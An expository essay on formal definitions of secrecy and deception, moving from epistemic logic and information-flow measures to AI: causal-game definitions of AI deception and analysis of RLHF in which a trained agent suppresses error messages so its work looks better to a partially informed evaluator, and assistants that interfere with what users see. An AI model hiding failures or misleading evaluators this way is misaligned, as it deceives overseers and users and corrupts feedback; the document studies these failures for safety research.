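Algorithmic knowledge treats encryption more realistically, but the result depends on which algorithm the modeller gives the observer. Suppose Alice knows that Bob's message is either "buy" or "sell", and the encryption method always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. She can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. If the modeller assumes she only tries decryption keys, he will wrongly conclude that the message is safe. Encryption that adds fresh randomness each time defeats this comparison, but she may have another method that the modeller has not thought of. The operator K avoids this problem because it assumes no limit on what she can compute.

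### An observer who forgets

Halpern and O'Neill recommended assuming that Alice remembers everything, which seems similarly cautious. This is right for a fixed secrecy requirement, but it can backfire when permissions change over time.

*Dynamic Policies Revisited* (Ahmadian and Balliu) gives the example of Alice, who subscribes to a streaming service and watches a film before her subscription runs out. Suppose we require that Alice never know more than the current policy allows. Once her subscription ends, the policy no longer allows her to know anything about the film, but she remembers it. The service therefore breaks the rule, even if it only shows her the message "No subscription!" from then on. *Very Static Enforcement of Dynamic Policies* (van Delft, Hunt and Sands, 2015) observes that such a rule makes every revocation retrospective, so nobody could ever use a permission that would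 later end.

Askarov and Chong (2012), in *Learning is Change in Knowledge*, limit what Alice newly learns instead. Let σ be the actual starting state, t what she has seen so far and v the next output. Write σ′ ≡ σ if the current policy requires that she not distinguish σ′ from σ. Their condition is

k(t·v) ⊇ k(t) ∩ { σ′ : σ′ ≡ σ }.

In other words, the new output may exclude a starting state only if Alice had already excluded it or the current policy lets her exclude it. "No subscription!" is now allowed. Unfortunately, so is showing her the whole film again after her subscription has ended, because she has already seen it.

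To catch this, Askarov and Chong also consider observers who forget. They model an observer as a machine whose state changes with each output, and define its knowledge as the set of the program's starting states that could have led the observer to its present state. Chong (2012), in *Language-based Information Security*, lists several such observers, including ones that keep every output, only the last few, or only a particular output, such as the second. Suppose a program outputs a secret x, which is 5, while the policy allows it, then outputs x again after the permission has ended.

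| What the observer keeps | Values of x still possible after the first output | After the second output | Does the second output breach the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every output | 5 | 5 | no |
| Only the latest output | 5 | 5 | no |
| Only the second output | all | 5 | yes |
| Nothing | all | all | no |

Askarov and Chong prove that an observer who remembers every output always knows at least as much as any other observer. Yet the program is secure against her and insecure against a weaker observer. Extra knowledge makes a breach more likely when there is a fixed limit on what an observer may know. But under a limit on new learning, what she already knows doesn't count, so an observer who remembers everything has less left to learn. The program is also secure against the observer who keeps only the latest output, because she still remembers the first 5 when the second arrives.

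Forgetful observers can learn even from outputs that look constant. In an example from van Delft and colleagues, a program first outputs x, as the policy allows. If x is positive, it next outputs 1 and the permission ends. Either way, it finishes by outputting 2 and then 3. The third output is therefore 2 if x is positive and 3 if it isn't, so an observer who remembers only that output learns whether x is positive. If it is, she learns this after the permission has ended.

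Ahmadian and Balliu think the problem is the change of policy. If Alice remembers the film, it makes no sense to adopt a policy under which she isn't allowed to know it. They call such a change *inconsistent*, and prove that without inconsistent changes, the observer with perfect recall is once again the hardest to keep secrets from.

Another of their examples supports this view well. A program shows an observer the average of Carol's and Dan's salaries, with both employees' permission. Carol then withdraws her permission, but Dan does not, and the program shows his salary. If the average was 50,000 and Dan earns 40,000, the observer can work out that Carol earns 60,000. Askarov and Chong's condition allows this for an observer who remembers everything, because she learned only Dan's salary from the second output, and the rest followed from what she already knew. On Ahmadian and Balliu's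 account, it was already too late for Carol to withdraw permission from an observer who remembers the average.

A streaming service, though, has good reason to end Alice's access even if she remembers the film perfectly, since it only wants to stop her watching it again. For such cases, Ahmadian and Balliu propose an observer who forgets everything whenever the policy changes. Real customers don't forget like this, but the assumption gives the right results. Once Alice's access ends, the service is allowed to show her "No subscription!" but not the film.

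### Which way is it safer to be wrong?

Apart from such limits on new learning, overestimating an observer's memory or information has the same effect as overestimating her reasoning. It is usually cautious when she must not find something out, and risky when she must be told. If we credit Alice with more than she has, her information set becomes smaller, which can make P_Alice φ false or K_Alice φ true, but never the reverse. So a proof that an idealised Alice considers φ possible also holds for the real Alice, but a proof that the idealised Alice knows φ may not.

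Suppose a bank must tell Alice about a new fee. By the definition of K, she would know about the fee even if the bank sent her the notice encrypted with a public key and never sent the decryption key. If she is also assumed to have perfect recall, the bank could show her the notice for a second and claim years later that she still knows about the fee.

It is just as risky to assume that the observer understands the system. For example, a database might always give the opposite of the true answer. An observer who knows this can reverse every answer and stay fully informed, but one who trusts the database will be wrong about everything she asks.

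Algorithmic knowledge can help with both secrecy and informing, but the choice of algorithm depends on the aim. The algorithm should include every method Alice might conceivably use if we want to keep a secret from her, but only the steps we are confident she will take if we want to inform her. Suppose Alice is a patient at a hospital that gives patients access to their own records. To protect other patients' records, the hospital should assume that she remembers every figure she has seen and can combine them all. To inform her of her own diagnosis, it should assume that she reads only the first page, reads it once, and may not remember it a week later.

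## Can deception be defined by what a human knows or believes?

A database that always denies that Bob is ill keeps his health secret, but it may also give Alice a false belief. A made-up example shows other ways secrecy and deception can combine. Alice is thinking of buying a product that is faulty with probability 0.2. An adviser, human or program, inspects the product and follows one of four protocols: it says nothing, reports honestly, always says "fine", or reports the opposite of what it found. Alice believes any report she hears and draws no conclusion from silence.

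| Protocol | Alice hears, if the product is faulty | Alice hears, if it is not | Is the product's condition secret from her? | Does she come to believe something false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | nothing | nothing | yes | no |
| Honest report | "faulty" | "fine" | no | no |
| Always "fine" | "fine" | "fine" | yes | yes, if the product is faulty |
| Inverted report | "fine" | "faulty" | no | yes, always |

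We decide whether the condition is secret by looking at the runs of the protocol that the adviser actually follows. The condition can be secret or not, and the adviser deceptive or not, in all four combinations, so secrecy neither implies nor excludes deception. Adding probabilities doesn't help, because an inverted report carries as much information about the product as an honest one (about 0.72 bits on average), and always saying "fine" carries as little as silence.

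### Nobody knows a falsehood

Suppose the product is faulty and the adviser says it is fine. We can't describe Alice's mistake as K_Alice(the product is fine), because an agent can only know what is true.

The operator K gives odd results for both deceptive protocols. If the adviser always says "fine", Alice hears the same thing in both runs, so she doesn't know whether the product is faulty, just as if the adviser had said nothing. If the adviser inverts its reports, it says "fine" only when the product is faulty. By the definition of K, Alice then knows that the product is faulty, even though the adviser has just told her it is fine.

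Logicians who study announcements met the same obstacle. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, explain that lying is impossible in the standard logic of public announcements, which describes knowledge. An announcement in that logic deletes every state where the announced sentence is false, so a false announcement would delete the actual state. They instead use a logic that Gerbrandy and Groeneveld introduced in 1997, in which all the states remain but listeners rule out the states where the sentence is false. A listener can then rule out the actual state and so have a false belief.

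### The runs that Alice takes to be possible

We can make a similar change to the runs framework. Let S be the actual system, and let S_A be the set of runs that Alice takes to be possible. Alice *believes* φ at (r, m), written B_Alice φ, if φ is true at every point (r′, m′) such that

r′ is in S_A and r′_Alice(m′) = r_Alice(m).

This would be the definition of knowledge if S replaced S_A. Unlike S, S_A can leave out the run that is actually happening, and Alice can have a false belief only if it does.

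In the example, Alice trusts reports because S_A contains only runs with an honest adviser. In every run in S_A where she hears "fine", the product is fine. The actual run, in which she hears "fine" about a faulty product, is not in S_A.

Her beliefs therefore depend on which protocols she thinks the adviser might follow. Suppose the product is faulty and the adviser always says "fine".

| Protocols Alice takes to be possible | What she believes when she hears "fine" | Is the belief true? |
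|---|---|---|
| Honest report | the product is fine | no |
| Honest report or always "fine" | neither | – |
| Always "fine" | neither | – |
| Inverted report | the product is faulty | yes |

The adviser does the same thing in every row, but Alice ends up with a false belief only in the first. Even an honest adviser will mislead a customer who is convinced that all advisers invert their reports. It seems wrong to call this adviser a deceiver, so deception must involve more than a report followed by a false belief. It matters why Alice has excluded the actual run. If the adviser promised her honest reports, the adviser is largely responsible for her mistake.

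The definition also needs a rule for observations that Alice had ruled out. Suppose she is sure that the adviser will report honestly, but it says nothing. No run in S_A contains this silence, so there are no points to check, and she trivially believes everything, including that the product is both fine and faulty. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, faces a similar problem when a lie contradicts what the listener already believes. He models one listener who accepts the lie and becomes inconsistent, one who rejects it, and one who revises earlier beliefs to accommodate it. Revision seems the most natural for Alice, who would presumably conclude that advisers can be silent. But the modeller then has to specify which runs she considers possible after the revision.

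### Measuring how far a belief moves from the truth

Belief in this sense is all or nothing. If Alice thinks the adviser occasionally misses a fault, hearing "fine" cannot make her believe that the product is fine, however confident it makes her. The same problem arose for secrecy in the cosmic-ray example, where the solution was to ask whether the observer's probabilities changed. Deception also depends on whether they moved towards the truth or away from it.

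Clarkson, Myers and Schneider, in *Belief in Information Flow*, measure exactly this. Let σ be the actual secret, b(σ) the probability an observer gives it before seeing a program's output, and b′(σ) the probability afterwards. The flow of information, in bits, is

Q = log₂ b′(σ) − log₂ b(σ).

Each bit of positive flow doubles the probability that the observer assigns to the truth, and each bit of negative flow, called *misinformation*, halves it.

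Their main example is an attacker who assigns a probability of 0.98 to the password being A, and 0.01 each to B and C. The password is C. He tries A, fails, and now thinks B and C equally likely. His belief is much closer to the truth, and Q is log₂(0.5/0.01), or about 5.64 bits. Earlier measures were based on the attacker's uncertainty, which has risen from 0.16 bits to 1 bit, so by those measures no information has flowed.

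The opposite can happen too. Another of their programs outputs a secret bit correctly with probability 0.99 and otherwise reverses it. An observer who initially thinks both values of the bit equally likely and sees a reversed output becomes much more certain, but of the wrong value. Her uncertainty falls by 0.92 bits, while Q is −5.64.

Now suppose Alice thinks the adviser misses about one fault in five but never reports a fault that isn't there. When she hears "fine", her probability of a fault falls from 0.2 to 0.05. If the product is faulty, the flow is log₂(0.05/0.2) = −2 bits. If it is fine, the flow is log₂(0.95/0.8), or about 0.25 bits. With an adviser who always says "fine", the average is

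0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0.25 ≈ −0.20 bits.

| Protocol | Flow if the product is faulty | Flow if it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest report | 2.32 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Always "fine" | −2 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Inverted report | −2 | −∞ | −∞ |

The sign of the average now separates the deceptive protocols from the others, which neither secrecy nor K could do. (Deceptive inflation and belief misalignment, two measures for trained AI systems, also compare what a human believes with the truth.)

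The infinite values arise because Alice is certain of a fault when she hears "faulty", so an inverted report about a good product leaves her giving the truth a probability of zero. Hussein (2012), in *Refining a Quantitative Information Flow Metric*, objects that Q has no lower limit and that it can exceed the size of the secret. The attacker above received 5.64 bits about a password that takes less than 1.6 bits to store. Clarkson and colleagues accept this, because it takes a lot of information to correct a belief that is badly wrong. Hussein instead proposes a bounded measure,

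Q′ = log₂(1 + b′(σ)) − log₂(1 + b(σ)),

which always lies between −1 and 1.

This change matters for deception because the bounded measure, Q′, can count a message as a gain for Alice even when it carries no information and makes her overconfident. For the adviser who always says "fine", Q′ is about −0.19 if the product is faulty and 0.12 if it isn't, which averages +0.05. Q′ is highest on average when she is certain that the product is fine. The original measure, Q, is highest on average when her probabilities match the real frequencies, so an uninformative message that moves her away from the correct figure of 0.2 always lowers its average. Infinite penalties are awkward, but a replacement for Q needs to keep this property.

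In the journal version of their paper, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider (2009) show that deterministic programs cannot produce misinformation in a model where the observer knows the program. Her observation of such a program is always compatible with the actual secret, so it can only rule out other possibilities, and the probability of the truth can't fall. All four of the adviser's protocols in the table are deterministic, so Alice's negative flow comes entirely from her mistake about which protocol the adviser follows.

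A program that makes random errors can misinform even someone who understands it perfectly. Clarkson and colleagues consider a password checker that gives the wrong answer a tenth of the time. If the attacker above tries A and the checker wrongly accepts it, the flow is −3.18 bits. But the average flow over both possible answers is 2.34 bits, compared with 5.64 for a checker that makes no errors. Similarly, an adviser that makes honest mistakes at a rate Alice correctly allows for will sometimes mislead her, but will inform her on average.

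### What does the deceiver believe?

Q does not refer to the adviser's beliefs, so the flow is −2 bits whether the adviser lied about the fault or had a broken instrument. Logics of lying distinguish these cases by putting conditions on the speaker.

Van Ditmarsch distinguishes three kinds of announcement. If a speaker a announces p, the announcement is

- *truthful* if B_a p, so the speaker believes it,
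- *lying* if B_a ¬p, so the speaker believes it is false,
- *bluffing* if neither holds.

A truthful announcement can be false if the speaker is mistaken. A lie succeeds if the listener believes it, but it is still a lie if she doesn't. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves the speaker's intention to be believed out of his formal definition of lying, although he includes it in his informal one.

He uses a riddle to show how lies and honest mistakes interact. Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two numbers are one apart. Anne truthfully says that she doesn't know Bill's number. If Bill had 1, he could now work out hers, because she would have either 0 or 2, and with 0 she would have known that he had 1. Bill has 3, so he still doesn't know her number, but he lies and says that he does. Anne concludes that he has 1 and says, "I know your number."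 She believes this, but she is wrong. Bill can now work out that she has 2, since with 4 she could not have believed him, so his earlier claim to know her number has become true.

Ågotnes and colleagues study *true lies*, which are false statements that become true when somebody announces them. Suppose the product is faulty and Alice has no opinion about it. The adviser tells her, "Either the product is fine or you believe that it is." Both halves are false. Since Alice has no opinion, the sentence could be true only if the product were fine, so if she accepts it, she comes to believe that the product is fine. Her new belief makes the second half true, and therefore the whole sentence. Someone who checked the adviser's words afterwards would find nothing false in them, but Alice would still be wrong about the product.

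Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, add intention and communication to the logic. They write I_a φ for "a intends φ" and C_ab φ for "a communicates φ to b". Communication of σ is *sincere* if

C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ,

and *intentional sincere communication* also requires I_a B_b σ, meaning that the speaker intends the listener to believe σ. Sincerity depends only on the speaker, whereas deception also depends on what happens to the listener. In their logic, anyone who communicates a sentence also communicates everything that follows from it. This is logical omniscience again, now applied to speech.

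### Deception in causal games

These logics take the speaker's beliefs and intentions as given, which is a problem if the speaker is a trained AI system and we can observe only its behaviour. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define all three ideas through behaviour, in *structural causal games*. Such a game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what affects what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if

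1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false,
3. S does not believe φ.

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. S intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is S's reason for choosing its policy over some alternative. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, S would be willing to switch to the alternative.

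Their example is a war game. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S either defends or retreats, and T sees S's choice and decides whether to attack. T wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, S always defends, and T attacks only if S retreats.

Suppose S is weak and T doesn't attack. T would also not have attacked if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. So T falsely believes that S is strong. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would retreat to collect the extra point, so S defends in order to prevent the attack. S doesn't believe that it is strong, so all three conditions hold.

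Yet T knows that S's policy is always to defend, so its probability that S is strong is 0.9 both before and after it sees S defend. By the definition based on S_A, T has no false belief, and by Clarkson and colleagues' measure the flow is zero. T made a good bet and lost, so it is at least doubtful that this is deception. The behavioural definition also makes belief depend on the stakes. Alice might buy a cheap product without a report, and so count as believing that it is fine, but refuse an expensive one with the same chance of a fault.

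However, the definition is precise enough for a program to check. Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways of training S not to deceive. The first removes the arrow from S's decision to T's decision during training, so that S has no incentive to influence T. The second, called *shielding*, starts with a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a better one only if a program finds that the new policy would not deceive in any possible situation.

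Both methods produced the best honest policy in the war game. In a second game, S sees a number and sends T a report, and T bets on the number. S usually gains if T is right, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on a particular wrong number. Shielding again produced the best honest policy. With the arrow removed, S learned nothing, because it could earn points only by influencing T. Removing the arrow, like noninterference, prevents good advice as well as bad. The second game has only one round and a target whose policy never changes, and the authors present the work as a proof of concept.

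### Doing without intention

Some definitions drop intention altogether. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in the survey *AI Deception*, borrow from the study of signals between animals. They call a signal deceptive if

1. the receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so,
2. the action is a rational response to what the receiver believes,
3. the receiver's belief differs from the signaller's.

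The last condition compares the receiver's belief with the signaller's, not with the truth. Suppose the adviser wrongly thinks the product is faulty and says "fine" to make a sale. Alice ends up with a true belief, but the signal still counts as deceptive, though many people would call it a failed attempt to deceive.

The conditions are also too weak, because an honest report can meet them when the listener is at fault. Suppose Alice is convinced that advisers invert their reports. The adviser honestly says "faulty", so she believes the product is fine and buys it. The adviser profits, her purchase is rational given her belief, and her belief differs from the adviser's, so all three conditions hold. Ward's definition can exclude this case because it requires intention, and an adviser that is only reporting what it found did not choose its words to make her buy.

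The benefit condition can also exclude too much. If an adviser inverts its report about a good product and loses the sale, Alice has a false belief but nobody has gained. Chen and colleagues use this condition partly to separate deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false content without gaining from the receiver's response.

### Misleading truths, omissions and honest mistakes

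Three more cases show how the definitions differ. In each, the product is faulty, Alice concludes that it is fine, and the adviser profits when she buys it.

- *Misleading truth.* The adviser knows about the fault and says, "It passed our safety test." This is true, but the test doesn't cover the fault.
- *Omission.* The adviser knows about the fault and says nothing. Alice expects advisers to mention faults.
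- *Honest mistake.* The adviser's instrument fails to detect the fault, and the adviser says "fine" and believes it.

| Definition | Misleading truth | Omission | Honest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, given the runs Alice takes to be possible | yes | yes | yes |
| Lie (van Ditmarsch) | no | only if the protocol makes silence informative | no |
| Insincere communication (Sakama and colleagues) | no | does not apply | no |
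| Deception in causal games (Sahbane and colleagues) | yes | yes | no |
| AI deception (Chen and colleagues) | yes | yes, if silence counts as a signal | no |

Any definition that examines only the words fails to count the misleading truth as deception. The adviser believes that the product passed the test and intends Alice to believe it too, so the statement even meets the definition of intentional sincere communication. That definition doesn't limit what else the adviser intends her to conclude, so Sakama and colleagues treat half-truths as a separate kind of dishonesty. We don't need a separate category if we look at Alice's beliefs. She assumes that an adviser who mentions a passed test doesn't know of a fault, and so excludes the run she is in.

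Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether an omission can be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* explains that if lying requires a statement, nobody can lie by failing to make one. But Van Ditmarsch argues that a muddy child who knows she is muddy can lie by not stepping forward when she should, if everyone knows the protocol. Deception is broader than lying, and Sakama and Caminada's *The Many Faces of Deception* (2010) gives logical definitions of deception by commission and by omission. In the runs framework, silence is another thing Alice can observe. It misleads her here because she expects advisers to mention faults, which she did not expect in the first example, where the same silence was harmless.

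The definitions based only on Alice's beliefs give the same result for honest mistakes as for lies. That may be acceptable if the aim is to protect her, since a false belief harms her equally whatever its cause, but it is a poor basis for blaming or retraining the adviser. Under the two behavioural and functional definitions, an honest mistake is not deception because the adviser shares Alice's belief. But an adviser can exploit this by avoiding inspecting products and persuading itself that they are all fine, so that its beliefs match those of the customers it misleads. Ward's definition partly prevents this. An adviser who would say "fine" whatever it observed does not count as believing that the product is fine, because its behaviour wouldn't change if it saw a fault.

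An adviser can also avoid causing false beliefs by announcing in advance that it never mentions faults. Alice then learns nothing from its silence and keeps her probability of 0.2. Under Ward's definition, the adviser may still count as deceiving her if she buys a faulty product, since she acts as though it were fine and an honest report would have stopped her. That result depends on comparing silence with honest reporting. If we instead compare it with a policy under which she would also have bought the product, the silence does not explain her decision. A rule against causing false beliefs permits this silence, so if Alice is entitled to hear about the fault, we need a separate requirement that the adviser tell her.

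## What do theory and experiments show when human beliefs are modelled?

So far we have taken the adviser's protocol as given. An AI system learns its protocol in training, and what it learns depends partly on what people believed when they judged its behaviour. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare examples of the system's behaviour, a program fits a reward function to their choices, and further training raises the system's score on that function. If people see only part of what the system did, they can reward only what looks good to them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what such training produces.

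### What the evaluator rewards

Let s be the sequence of states that the world passes through while the system does a task, and let G(s) be its *return*, the total value to the evaluator of everything that happens. She doesn't see s. She sees a sequence of observations o, and gives each possible s a probability B(s | o). These probabilities form the *belief matrix* B, with a row for each o and a column for each s. After seeing o, she expects a return of

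(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s).

The model doesn't require her to reason well. Her beliefs can be anything, as long as each row adds up to 1. When she compares o with o′, she prefers o with probability

σ( β [ (B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′) ] ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the two look equally good, she chooses at random. Otherwise, the larger the positive number β is, the more likely she is to pick the one that looks better.

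Standard RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Suppose that each s always produces the same observations, O(s). With unlimited comparisons, the algorithm then learns the function

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

up to an added constant. This is the return as it appears to the evaluator. Write J(π) for the average of G when the system follows the policy π, and J_obs(π) for the average of G_obs. The developers want a policy that maximises J, but training gives them one that maximises J_obs. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on people's choices without fitting a separate reward function.

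### Looking better while being worse

The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The *overestimation error* E⁺(s) is the amount by which G_obs(s) exceeds G(s), or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* E⁻(s) is the amount by which G(s) exceeds G_obs(s), or zero. Write Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) for their averages under π. Compared with a reference policy π_ref, a policy π exhibits

- *deceptive inflation* if Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref), so that the evaluator overestimates it more and it looks better,
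- *overjustification* if Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref), so that she underestimates it less but it is actually worse.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an advisor. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work. Spending the whole hour on it would leave the advisor better informed but leave no time to plan.

Their Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations. Let π* maximise J but not J_obs, and let π_obs maximise J_obs but not J. Then π_obs must exhibit deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

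The proof is short. At most one of the two errors is nonzero for any s, so E⁺(s) − E⁻(s) = G_obs(s) − G(s). Averaging over a policy gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π_obs looks better than π* but is worse, the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, which we can write as

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If it is the first, we have deceptive inflation, and if it is the second, overjustification.

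The theorem mostly follows from the definitions. If a policy looks better but is worse, the evaluator's errors must have shifted in its favour. The substantial claim is that training maximises J_obs. The theorem doesn't establish how often the best-looking policy differs from the best policy.

Unlike Ward's definition of deception, the definition of deceptive inflation does not mention intention. It also reduces everything the evaluator believes to a single number, her estimate of the return. If she wrongly thinks that one task went well and another went badly, the two mistakes can cancel, and then neither the overestimation error nor the underestimation error includes them.

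### The installation example

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, which lets programs compute on graphics chips. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a successful CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, and the evaluator values a hidden failure r less than a visible one. She sees only a log. If the log shows the drivers but not CUDA, the agent either stopped after installing the drivers or hid a failed CUDA installation. Let p_H be the probability she then gives to a hidden failure.

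Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, r = 1 and p_H = 0.5.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs | Ē⁺ | Ē⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

If the agent suppresses errors, half the runs succeed and are worth 11. The other half fail and are worth −5, but their logs show only the drivers. The evaluator thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped (worth 1) or hidden a failure (worth −5), so she values these runs at −2. The policy therefore appears to be worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5, when its true value is (11 − 5)/2 = 3. In this case of deceptive inflation, training selects the policy over normal logging.

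Suppression looks better than normal logging whenever p_H < 5/(5 + r), which is 5/6 here. To prevent this, the evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

A suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the agent accepts a worse outcome to avoid seeming to hide something. Suppose the installation works only one time in ten and p_H = 0.9. The best policy is now to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the evaluator values it at −4.4 because she suspects a hidden failure. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth only −2.5, but she values it correctly, so training selects it.

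In a second example, the agent installs Python and then, optionally, NumPy, a library for numerical work. Normal logging reports only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. The agent can instead print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read. With a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to install NumPy with normal logging. If the evaluator is 90% sure that no message means success, training produces an agent that skips NumPy and lets her assume it is installed. If she is only 10% sure, training produces an agent that prints the long log.

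Lang and colleagues checked these predictions on a simulated evaluator, varying the evaluator's beliefs and the size of the penalties. For each example, they fitted a reward function to the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of state sequences and computed the best policy for that function. In the CUDA example, the learned policy changed exactly as predicted, and in the NumPy example it differed from the prediction in only four settings. The experiments confirm the algebra in very small environments but did not include people or language models.

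### An evaluator who knows the policy

In Appendix D.2, Lang and colleagues consider an evaluator who knows the agent's policy and how the environment works, and who updates her beliefs perfectly. For her, J_obs(π) = J(π), because her estimate after each set of observations is the average return of the runs that could have produced them, and averaging those estimates gives the average return of all runs. She could give correct feedback without watching the agent, by calculating the policy's average return.

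She may still misjudge individual runs, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. In the CUDA example, if she knows that the agent always suppresses errors, she takes a missing message as certain evidence of failure, so p_H = 1 and she correctly values the policy at 3. If she knows that the agent always stops, p_H = 0. The theorem's belief matrix is fixed, although no single value of p_H is right for both policies.

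So the failure occurs only if the evaluator's beliefs about the policy are mistaken or incomplete, much as Alice's false beliefs required a set of runs that left out the actual one. Incomplete beliefs are enough to cause it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to follow any of the three policies in the table, and the evaluator knows this. By Bayes' rule, p_H = 1/3, and the policies look as follows.

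| After installing the drivers, the agent | J | J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −1 |
| tries CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and suppresses errors | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Her estimates are right on average across the three policies, but training selects the policy that looks best, which is the one she overestimates. Training therefore makes her beliefs inaccurate, though they were accurate beforehand.

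### What feedback cannot reveal

One possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the evaluator can see and what she believes, so that it can look for a return function that explains her choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2 shows that even with unlimited feedback and a perfectly accurate B, the algorithm can't distinguish G from G + G′ + c, where c is a constant and G′ is any return function with B·G′ = 0. They call the set of these functions G′ the *ambiguity*.

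In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only an average of the values she assigns to the two kinds of success. Both values are actually 10, but if she thinks the two kinds of success are equally likely, values of 110 for success with errors suppressed and −90 for success with normal logging would lead to the same choices. An algorithm that inferred those values would train the agent to suppress errors, even though it had modelled her beliefs correctly.

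The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The only sequences she confuses are stopping after Python and installing NumPy quietly. Feedback on the sequences she can identify determines the value of stopping, and the average then gives the value of the quiet installation. In cases like this, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

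In four settings, two from each example, Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that modelled the evaluator's beliefs. Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four. The other version found it in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck, because the feedback was ambiguous there too. In the remaining setting, it still learned to suppress errors.

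The evaluator can't always solve the problem by choosing her feedback cleverly, either. Suppose an agent has three actions, a, b and c, and the results of b and c look identical to her, so standard training must assign them the same reward. Action c is best, but occasionally goes wrong and gives the result of a. No feedback then makes c the unique best choice. If the reward for the results of b and c is higher than the reward for a, training selects b, which never gives the result of a. If it is lower, training selects a.

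In practice, a developer would also have to find out what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues point out that beliefs differ between people, and that nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about. They also suggest letting evaluators question the system, which raises the problem of eliciting the system's latent knowledge.

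### When a helpful assistant hides things

The agent that suppresses errors has learned the wrong goal. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with the right goal would ever hide anything. In an *assistance game*, a human and an assistant share one reward function, but only the human knows what it is. In the paper's version, each may also see things the other doesn't.

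Often the assistant does best by being open. Suppose its attempt to install CUDA has a 50% chance of success, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, she shouldn't run it, so they get 0. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only after a success, and they get 0.5 on average. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to obstruct the human's view if she also plays optimally.

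This changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software, but it can influence her only by removing entries from the list. She picks a version and gains 1 if it works. The assistant should remove all the incompatible versions. This is *observation interference*, because leaving the list alone would give her a more informative signal about the world and have the same effect on everything else. One signal is more informative than another if we could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but couldn't produce the first from the second in this way.

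Showing fewer versions leads to a better choice because a user who knows the assistant's policy learns more from the shortened list, namely that every version on it is compatible. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. They prove that individual actions must sometimes interfere, but that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids interference at the policy level.

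They avoid calling this deception, because a user who knows the policy can still form accurate probabilities. But the shortened list works just as well for a user who assumes it is complete. She picks a compatible version while falsely believing that the missing ones are unavailable. A strict ban on causing false beliefs would forbid this useful filter, though a note saying "incompatible versions hidden" would prevent the false belief. Emmons and colleagues prove that interference is unnecessary if the assistant can send the user unlimited messages without penalty, but they warn that real messages take time to read and can be misunderstood.

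An assistant might also interfere with what a user sees in order to learn her preferences. Suppose it wants to know whether she prefers computers with fast graphics chips, but only ordinary machines are available. It could present one of them as a graphics machine and see which she picks. This counts as interference even at the level of policies, and a user who trusted the screen would be wrong about what she was choosing. The assistant does not need to do this if both sides can communicate freely.

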